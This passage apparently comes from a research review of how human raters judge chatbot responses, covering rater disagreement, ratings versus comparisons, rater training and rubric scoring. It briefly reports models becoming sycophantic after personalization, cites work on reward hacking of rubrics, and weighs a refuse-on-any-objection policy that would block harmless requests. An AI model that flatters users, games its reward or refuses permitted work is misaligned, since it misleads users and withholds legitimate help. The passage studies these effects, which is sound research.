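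Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small group picks one model for everyone. Random panels of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the whole US sample than representative panels of 100 people did. Panels of 100 White participants chose slightly better than representative panels for the whole sample, but worse for its non-White members. When the most popular model in the US sample was among the responses on offer (usually four), participants rated it highest only 45% of the time.

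In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed the difference in topics by having the same people judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity, and removed 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 each answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns for every conversation.

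Which group's raters agreed most with each other depended on the statistic. Latino raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than other groups, but by the share of a group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Both statistics measure agreement within a group, and raters in a group can agree with each other without differing from other groups. DICES has 36,400 sets of ratings but only 13 to 25 raters in each ethnic group, so a few unusual raters could shape a group's result, and adding more conversations would not change that.

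*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a different team at Meta, is the largest comparison across countries. The team surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four short responses. For most prompts, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

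These two scales accounted for little of the variation between countries in this study, although they are known for separating countries in the World Values Survey. Within every country, people's average scores spread widely around the balanced midpoint, with a substantial share of people in each of the four corners.

Some of that spread must be noise, because each person answered only about 14 prompts on these scales, or seven per scale if evenly divided. If people picked at random among the three written responses, their averages would also cluster around the midpoint, and nearly a third would land more than 0.15 away from it on a 0-to-1 scale. Comparing each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread is real. The small differences between countries are more certain, because averaging over 3,000 people removes nearly all of this noise.

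Group averages can differ noticeably and still predict individual preferences poorly. If 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer the longer answer, two people from the same group agree 52% of the time and two people from different groups 48%. A developer who knew only a user's group would guess their preference correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% without it.

### Preferences that nobody could express

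Raters can disagree only about differences between the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values and 30% contained one that leaned towards security, so a rater who wanted either kind of answer usually could not choose one.

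To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" all at once, and the shares rose to 60% and 53%. They then trained models towards each end of the two scales, using another language model in place of the raters. Models trained on PRISM's original responses hardly beat the untrained ones, but those trained on the more varied responses won about 70–90% of comparisons after fine-tuning.

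The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Researchers could use these explanations to test the motives that *Diverging Preferences* had to infer, although people can misreport their reasons. Community Alignment's disagreement rates are hard to compare with those of other datasets, because responses written to differ in values will divide raters more often.

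### A majority, several models or a rule

A developer whose raters disagree can train on the majority's choice, train different models for different people, or write a policy that decides the case regardless of how raters vote.

Majority voting makes sense when there is a right answer. In HelpSteer2, one response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, for a problem that it does not solve. Raters who miss this error should be outvoted. But voting also overrules the minority when raters differ only in taste. If 60% of raters prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, a large enough panel will almost always label the long answer as better. The outcome also depends on who votes, as the panels drawn from PRISM showed.

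A single model trained on everyone's preferences can still serve individuals fairly well. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 of them talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first had no extra training. The second was trained on all the PRISM preferences together. The third was trained on them too, but also learned a short code for each person, which was placed before their prompt. The fourth was given a written description of the person.

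On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled version 4.33 points above the untrained one and the personal version 5.78 points above it. The personal code therefore added only about 1.5 points, and it made no significant difference to which version participants ranked first. The version with written descriptions scored 3.61 points below the untrained one, largely because its answers were shorter.

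The case for separate models is stronger than this small gain suggests. The median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, too few to learn much about a person's tastes. The original responses also contained little variety in values and were limited to about 50 words, so the data could hardly show who prefers long answers. Differences over length were the most common source of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. Better data might show a larger benefit, but only up to a point, because people are not perfectly consistent. When PRISM-X participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favorite in only 68.8% of cases.

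Models for individuals seem more promising than models for demographic groups, because people within a group differ so much. They suit cases like the necklace, where giving one user a short answer doesn't disadvantage anyone else. Participants were more comfortable with personalization based on their stated preferences or ratings than with inferences from their background or behavior (74.2 versus 52.5 out of 100 for acceptability). But a model that learns what a person rewards also learns their weaknesses, and both versions trained on PRISM preferences became more sycophantic.

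A written policy makes most sense where the answer affects other people or the developer must be able to defend it. Whether a model should explain how to hit a pet depends on more than the user's taste, and it would be hard to justify advising some users to do it because similar users liked the answer. The developer can also write a policy for ambiguous requests, such as asking the PostgreSQL user what they want. Critics can see and dispute a written rule more easily than a decision made implicitly by taking the majority label.

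It is difficult to decide what the rule should be and who should write it. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of refusing whenever anyone thinks that answering would be unsafe. If one objection were enough, and each rater had a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless request, a panel as large as that of DICES would block nearly all such requests. The policy therefore has to specify which reasons for objecting count. DICES offers one way to check such decisions. It includes a safety expert's label for each conversation alongside the 104 raters' judgments, so a developer can see where the expert disagrees with most of the raters.

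Automatic evaluations can also give a model lower scores for following its developer's policy. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores other models' answers. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judging model always ranked compliance above refusal. On six others, one response was a request for clarification, and it lost in five cases. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. A developer with a policy on refusals would then need a separate test of whether its model follows that policy.

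## Experiments that change the question: comparisons, ratings and instructions

A rater's answer depends partly on what the developer asks. Researchers have measured this effect by keeping the responses fixed and changing the form of the judgment, the instructions or the interface. Most of these experiments compare the two most common forms, pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings.

### The case for each format

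Comparing responses is easier for raters than scoring them. A rater who scores responses from 1 to 5 has to remember on Friday what counted as a 3 on Monday. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating dialogue systems, argues that people's perception is inherently relative, so they can choose the better of two dialogues without remembering a fixed standard. Comparisons also cancel out differences in generosity between raters, and they can record a difference too small to change a response's score. They suit the Bradley-Terry loss, which requires only a winner and a loser.

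Researchers usually treat the steps on a rating scale as equal without saying so, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). Squared-error loss also treats them as equal, because it penalises confusing a 1 with a 2 as much as confusing a 4 with a 5, whatever those numbers mean to the rater. The paper also cites a 2007 finding from machine translation that raters took longer and agreed less when they scored outputs than when they ranked them.

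The main argument for ratings is that they record how good a response is. If a model writes two false explanations of why the sky is blue, one of them still wins the comparison, and only a rating would show that both are bad. The number of ratings needed also grows more slowly than the number of possible comparisons. Five responses to a prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs, and 50 responses form 1,225 pairs. Developers can reduce the number of judgments by asking only for the best and the worst response in a set. With four responses, those two choices show which response is preferred in five of the six pairs. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes this method, called best-worst scaling, as efficient and reliable.

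### Ties and reversals

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same responses. The study is now dated because the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model. Four people rated each of 1,000 responses from 1 to 7, and four people judged each of 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting a response rated 5 as preferred to one rated 4.

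The two formats gave different results for most pairs. In the paper's tables, the mismatch is 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks. The introduction seems to have these figures reversed. Both figures include all pairs on which one format gave a winner and the other a tie, which is a much milder conflict than two opposite winners.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a more controlled version of the experiment on 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data. The same 33 computer science graduate students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The table breaks down the mismatches in both studies by type.

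| Judgments | Same result in both formats | Tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, people | 40.6% | 45.0% | 14.2% |
| Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 42.0% | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, people | 60% | 28% | 12% |

People reversed the winner between ratings and comparisons on about one pair in seven in the first study and one in eight in the second. Most mismatches involved a tie. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people rated about 80% of responses above 4 out of 7 and gave many a 7. Two responses rated 7 count as a tie even if the rater would choose one of them in a comparison. But this cannot explain all the mismatched ties, because 17.5% of the pairs tied in the comparisons but not in the ratings.

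Neither study had people repeat a judgment in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the format. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of it. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people on comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By that measure, a fourth person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Scoring the table the same way gives 63% agreement between the two formats, so changing the format changed the result about as often as changing the person did.

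Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons may measure different things, but a weaker interpretation also fits their data. One student's rating and comparison agreed on the winner somewhat better (a kappa of 0.50) than two students' answers in the same format did (0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons). The researchers also found little overlap between the items with large disagreements in each format. However, with only two students per item, one careless answer is enough to put an item on either list.

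Their study does not support the claim that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded comparisons. Two students agreed on the winner, or that there was no difference, on 54% of pairs when the researchers derived the winner from ratings and on 59% when the students chose it directly. But opposite winners were also more common with direct choices (19% of pairs, compared with 14%).

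The separate ratings also helped check for position bias, which had been a problem in the HelpSteer2-Preference data. The students preferred the first response more often than the second (43% and 37%), but they also rated the first responses higher when they saw each response alone, so those responses were probably better.

A larger panel could separate the effect of the format from momentary errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides suitable data, with 25 ratings of each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, and 12,500 pairwise judgments. Averaging 25 judgments removes most independent error, so if the average rating still conflicted with the majority choice, that would be better evidence that the format matters.

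### The format of the final test

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format affects which model looks better. They had too few human judgments for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model.

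When people compared responses directly, a random Alpaca-7B response won 33.9% of the time. Responses picked by a reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by one trained on comparisons won 45.1%. When people rated the responses and the researchers compared the scores, the ratings-trained model's picks improved on the random response by 5 points and the comparison-trained model's picks by 4.3. Each reward model did best when people used the format it was trained on.

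The evidence for this symmetry is thin. A win rate based on 553 instructions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment shows that direct comparisons favoured the comparison-trained model by 5.9 points, an advantage that did not appear in the ratings. That model had also learned from more judgments of the same responses, with 46,500 comparisons against the other model's 24,600 ratings. The comparisons cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150, partly because the researchers asked GPT-3.5 about every pair in both orders.

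When people compare two models, the result can depend on which outputs the researcher shows them. *Compare without Despair* (2024) had people judge several pairs of outputs from the same two models for each input. Where the two models' outputs were hardest to tell apart, people's preference between the models was inconsistent for most inputs.

### Joint and separate evaluation

Changing the question can reverse a person's preference. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is probably because people give more weight to the size of the prize when they have to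 answer with an amount of money.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked everyone how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, but varied whether they saw one dictionary or two. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both (joint evaluation) offered $19 for the intact dictionary and $27 for the torn one. People who saw only one (separate evaluation) offered $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000.

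Chatbot responses also have features that are easy to judge alone, such as tone and layout, and others that are harder, such as accuracy. A rater who reads only that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea might find the explanation charming and give it a 4. If the rater also sees the correct explanation, the contradiction gives them a reason to check. Joint evaluation is not always more valid, however, because most users see one answer at a time, and a side-by-side display may lead raters to reward a difference that users would never notice.

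Raters see responses together when they compare them, but they can score responses either together or separately. Both studies in the table collected separate ratings, so switching from comparisons to ratings changed both the kind of answer raters gave and what they saw. Either change could have caused the reversals, as could ordinary inconsistency.

### Ratings with both responses in view

For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters saw both responses from the start. They rated each one and then chose one of six strengths of preference. A seventh option, "neither response is valid", was for pairs so bad that choosing the better response would be pointless.

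Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings. For 93.4% of the strong preferences, the ratings differed by three or four points. The two formats agreed much more closely than in the other two studies, but the procedure encouraged this, because a rater who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The correlation also uses averages of the most similar judgments, which contain less noise than one person's answers.

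The preferences did seem to add finer distinctions, since raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But random choices could also produce this figure, because each pair had three to five raters and only the three most similar judgments were kept, which can inflate agreement too. If raters see no difference and, lacking a tie option, call one response slightly better at random, the three kept judgments will match 25% of the time with three raters, 62.5% with four and always with five.

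Repeating the comparisons would show whether such fine distinctions are real. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small retest in which slight preferences had low consistency, which suggests that many are weak or unstable.

Wang and colleagues compared training methods, and their full RewardBench results show where the reward models differed. The benchmark has 2,985 tasks, and the overall score is the average over four categories.

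| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

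The best model trained on comparisons alone scored 0.3 points below the model trained on helpfulness ratings. If every task counted equally, the gap would be about nine tasks out of 2,985. Sampling error alone gives a score near 93 a margin of about 0.9 points, and more in the smaller categories. The ranking of the methods also changes between categories. Plain Bradley-Terry training was weakest on safety but better than ratings on reasoning.

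The combined method reached 94.1, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard at the time. Training on ratings and then comparisons gained 0.7 points over ratings alone. The other 0.4 came from ExPO, a technique that moves a model's weights further in the direction training has already taken them. ExPO is unrelated to the format of the judgments, and Wang and colleagues report no ratings-only model that used it.

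These results, from one benchmark in 2024, suggest that a developer could train about equally good reward models from ratings or comparisons if the same raters gave both and their judgments were carefully filtered. They don't show which format is better for raters who see responses one at a time, or which gives a better policy after reinforcement learning. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on preferences derived from differences between ratings. These models did comparatively poorly, so a developer who wants comparisons should probably collect them directly.

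### Side-by-side judgments of translations, paintings and gestures

An experiment on machine translation comes closer to separating the effect of the kind of answer raters give from the effect of what they see. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators perform three tasks on the same translations of news. In the first, they saw one translation and marked the type and severity of each error, and the researchers calculated a score from these marks. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better and by how much, or that the two were about the same. The same three people judged each translation in all three tasks.

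| Task | Agreement on the winner (alpha), Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Ties, Chinese–English | Ties, English–German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 | 7.4% | 6.9% | Baseline |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 | 16.6% | 11.5% | About 20% more |
| Choosing the better one | 0.238 | 0.240 | 18.6% | 16.2% | About 60% less |

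Asking translators only to choose a winner saved a great deal of time but raised agreement very little. Agreement rose most when they saw both texts and still marked individual errors. Seeing the texts side by side may therefore help more than being asked which is better, but Song and colleagues note that the gains in agreement were not significant.

Side-by-side viewing had a clearer effect on how consistently translators treated the same error in two translations. When two Chinese–English translations shared an error, translators marked it in the same place in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations singly and 68% of the time when they saw them side by side. Practice may explain part of this rise, because the translators had marked single translations in 2023, a year before the other two tasks, and the share also rose to 47% for translations that had not appeared side by side.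 Song and colleagues suggest that seeing translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general.

Separate scoring gave the fewest ties here, the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues found with human raters, probably because the scales differ. Error scores can take many values, so two translations rarely get the same one. Scores can also differ when both translations contain the same mistake but the translator notices it in only one. On a seven-point scale with many 7s, outputs of different quality end up with the same score.

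Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a clearer advantage for comparisons, this time with images. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between experts was 0.795 when their rankings came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of category and criterion.

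Each expert had to make 612 comparisons for every criterion but only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they equalised the number of judgments. They still needed the ratings to give the rankings a meaningful scale, so they chose paintings that the experts had scored similarly as fixed points. Without these fixed points, two methods of calculating scores from the same comparisons gave noticeably different results.

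*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested computer-generated gestures and found that people took 25 seconds per comparison and 31 per rating, and that comparisons were also more reliable. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items, so comparing every pair in a large set still takes longer than rating every item.

### Teaching raters how to choose

Developers can also keep the format and change what they tell raters. The most systematic experiments on this used a simple computer game rather than text. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid and asked which they preferred. The participants had first learned from the researchers how the game awards points, so they knew what a good path was.

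Even when people know the rewards, they can compare paths in different ways. Suppose each move loses one point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. From the same square, one three-move path collects two coins while heading away from the goal, and another collects none while heading towards it. The first path has the higher total so far (−1 compared with −3), called its partial return. The second has less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible play. Most RLHF methods for such tasks assume that people judge by partial return. If people judge by regret instead, the algorithm will learn the wrong reward from their choices.

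The researchers tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm. They showed participants each path's partial return or regret, with about 40 people per group. Participants' preferences became significantly more consistent with the quantity they saw, although nobody told them to use it. A developer could not use this method because calculating those quantities requires the reward that RLHF is supposed to learn.

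Training people was more practical. Groups of ten learned to calculate either regret or partial return and use it to choose, and their choices followed the rule they were taught much more closely than an untrained group's did. The reward learned from the regret group's choices was better than the one learned from the untrained group's, but the reward learned from the partial return group's choices was worse. When other groups of ten had to apply their training to a new game, only those taught partial return moved significantly towards their rule. The researchers suspect that calculating regret was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more difficulty concentrating.

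Changing only the question had a small and less predictable effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but this unintentionally shifted choices significantly towards regret.

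The groups were small, and the significance tests compared individual choices rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that their distinction mostly disappears when raters judge single responses from a language model. They expect it to matter more for longer tasks, such as judging an agent's sequence of actions. In the game, the researchers could check whether conformity improved the learned reward, but chatbot developers usually have no known reward to check against. They may therefore not notice if teaching raters a rule makes them agree more without making their judgments more accurate.

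People may also change their answers if they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their decisions when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Those participants were playing a bargaining game, so the effect on comparisons of chatbot responses has yet to be tested.

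### Examples, tools, interfaces and wording

Worked examples seem to help when a language model does the labeling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* measured how often different labeling procedures matched its original human labels. Language models whose work people had curated agreed with 87% of the labels on objective questions and 77% on subjective ones. Adding examples selected for each new pair raised these figures to 93% and 84%. People working without language-model tools reached 81% and 76%. The tools thus made little difference on subjective questions, where there is less to look up. The comparison may favour the assisted procedures, because the original raters' guidelines also covered the use of language models.

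Agreement between raters can fall after an interface is redesigned, even when raters are consulted on the design. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, worked with six experienced raters at Google to design a new screen that made texts easier to read and let raters highlight a word wherever it occurred in the article and the summaries. Average kappa on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. But the task was also harder, because raters now ranked as many top summaries as they liked instead of picking one out of five, and they had used the old screen for six months. Over the last 100 items kappa recovered to 0.52, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the fall.

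All six raters called the highlighting tool useful, yet one never used it and others used it rarely. Gooding and colleagues suspect raters may have praised it to please their employer. Developers testing a new interface should look at how raters use it as well as what they say about it.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites earlier work in which how researchers framed their questions affected the results of human evaluations. Ghafouri and colleagues add that ratings can depend on the order of the items and on the reference point people use.

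Asking raters to confirm their choices is unlikely to catch such effects. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had participants compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which psychologists call choice blindness. A rater who approves a recorded preference may therefore be approving the opposite of what they chose. This does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since participants may have forgotten which text was which.

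## Scoring against a rubric

A developer can also divide the question into the separate criteria of a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), whose *Autorubric* is a software framework for this kind of scoring, argue that developers can then measure agreement on each criterion and see which ones a model fails. The evidence is mixed on whether raters also agree more when they use a rubric.

### Scales, rules and checklists

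Some rubrics use the same attribute scales for every prompt. NVIDIA's HelpSteer raters, for example, scored each response for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A verbosity score only describes a response's length, so the developer still has to decide whether to reward or penalize it, and by how much.

Raters use other rubrics to check for broken rules. For Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, DeepMind wrote rules such as not pretending to be human, and raters judged whether a response broke a particular rule. Raters can catch unacceptable responses this way, but they can miss useless ones that break no rules.

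Recent work on reinforcement learning often uses a checklist written for a single prompt, with a weight for each yes-or-no criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. Here is a five-item rubric for the blue sky question:

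| Criterion | Weight | A: correct and plain | B: correct but technical | C: vague | D: clear but false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Uses only words a ten-year-old knows | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the sky to something familiar | 2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Stays under 100 words | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a false cause | −4 | No | No | No | Yes |
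| **Reward** | | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Response D earns 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points for its style and nothing on the last item, because it gives a false cause. The absolute values of the weights add up to 15, so its reward is 6/15, or 0.40. Response C meets fewer of the positive criteria but gets 4 points for saying nothing false. C and D tied under the earlier three-item rubric, which had no penalty for false statements.

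Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract penalties and divide by the positive weights alone. D then scores (6 − 4)/11, or 0.18, and A scores 0.82. Both formulas rank these four responses in the same order, but the gap between A and D is 0.47 under the first and 0.64 under the second, which matters if the training algorithm uses the size of the gap. *Autorubric* also raises any negative total to zero, so a bad response and a much worse one can receive the same score.

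### Writing, weighting and scoring

Rubric scoring requires writing the criteria, deciding how much each counts, and checking responses against them. People or models can do any of these tasks. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, and a language model scores the responses. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on rubrics from a collection in which the criteria were also written automatically.

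OpenAI has also drawn criteria from the public. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to elicit the values behind people's preferences on contested prompts and turn them into rubrics that others can inspect. Scores based on these rubrics predicted out-of-sample human rankings. Unlike a vote, such a rubric can show why people preferred a response. The developer still has to choose whom to ask and decide what to do when their values conflict.

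Weights get less attention than criteria, and often nobody has a good reason for choosing a weight of 3 rather than 5. Developers can sometimes estimate weights from overall scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions, using the teaching assistants' total marks. For three of the questions, a weighted sum of the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. But the teaching assistants had apparently calculated those marks by adding up points, and an overall preference between two chatbot responses may not be a sum of scores on separate criteria.

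### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

If rubrics produce agreement, experts in the subject should agree when they use them. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 responses.

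The psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a written description of each level. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings. They scored the responses separately, without knowing which model wrote each one, and gave 8,640 scores in total.

The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves, along with Krippendorff's alpha.

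| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
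| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

An ICC below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. The ICC for all factors pooled was 0.269, slightly above the 0.241 that Broukhim and colleagues found for members of the public who rated ordinary chatbot responses without a rubric. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but expertise and a detailed rubric did not guarantee agreement.

Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of a score from the mean of the three scores. It was 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. They emphasize that disagreement was widest on suicide and self-harm, although their table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant,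 but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256 points, so it could be quite small.

Much of the disagreement was in one direction, with Rater A scoring higher than Rater C in 52% of cases and lower in 15%. They differed most on boundaries, where A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2.

The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists for 45 to 60 minutes each. Psychiatrist A looked first for direct harm and was fairly satisfied with a response that avoided it. Psychiatrist B worried about responses so cold or generic that the person would close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context. C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to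 be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more calibration would not resolve it. The interviews support the first claim better than the second. For boundaries, the rubric describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as "Clear role statement; recommends professional care when warranted". A response that recommends a doctor but never discloses that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. If the rubric had separate items for disclosing this and for recommending professional help, A and C would probably have mostly agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but a developer could settle that openly by setting the weight of each item.

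The negative alpha for boundaries may simply reflect a constant difference in strictness, which is a milder explanation than the researchers give. They take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But if A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1 even though neither had ranked any response above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so on average the psychiatrists did not rank the responses in opposite orders.

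The harm scores are harder to interpret. On the printed scales, 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood should mean that C saw little danger, but the paper treats them as evidence that C saw the most. If the printed scales are right, most of C's harm scores were close to the safe end, and the low ICC for harm could partly reflect how little the responses differed.

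Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study could not measure how consistently they would have scored the same response again. Psychiatrist C's pattern on boundaries is too regular to be carelessness, but momentary variation could account for much of the disagreement on relevance or correctness. Each clinical approach also reflects the view of only one psychiatrist.

### Why other clinicians agreed

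Clinicians agreed far more when they used VERA-MH, a rubric for judging how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians who had calibrated their judgments. In the human validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated each simulated conversation independently, and the researchers used their ratings to establish a consensus.

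VERA-MH rates chatbot conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot detects possible risk and whether it guides the user to human care. The judge works through a flow of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with the most serious problems in each dimension. As soon as the judge finds a problem, its severity determines the rating for that dimension. Only a conversation with no problems gets the top rating. VERA-MH does not add up points, so a chatbot cannot make up for a dangerous reply with a warm tone.

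| | The psychiatrist study | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| What clinicians judged | One response to one message | A whole simulated conversation |
| Subject | Ten types of risk, from psychosis to ADHD | Suicide risk only |
| Scale | Eight factors, each from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, each with three levels or "not relevant" |
| Questions behind a score | One description per level, often with several parts | A sequence of narrow questions |
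| Statistic | ICC for a single rater | Chance-corrected agreement |
| Result | 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.77 |

Some of the gap may come from the statistics. The psychiatrists' ICC counted it as disagreement when one rater was consistently stricter than another. Belli and colleagues describe their coefficient only as chance-corrected, so it may also be weighted, which would count neighboring ratings as partial agreement. The material also matters, because VERA-MH's simulated users range from people at high risk to a control group with no suicidal thoughts, and clinicians can easily agree that a dimension is not relevant when nobody has mentioned suicide. The psychiatrists had fewer easy cases because nearly every message described a mental health problem.

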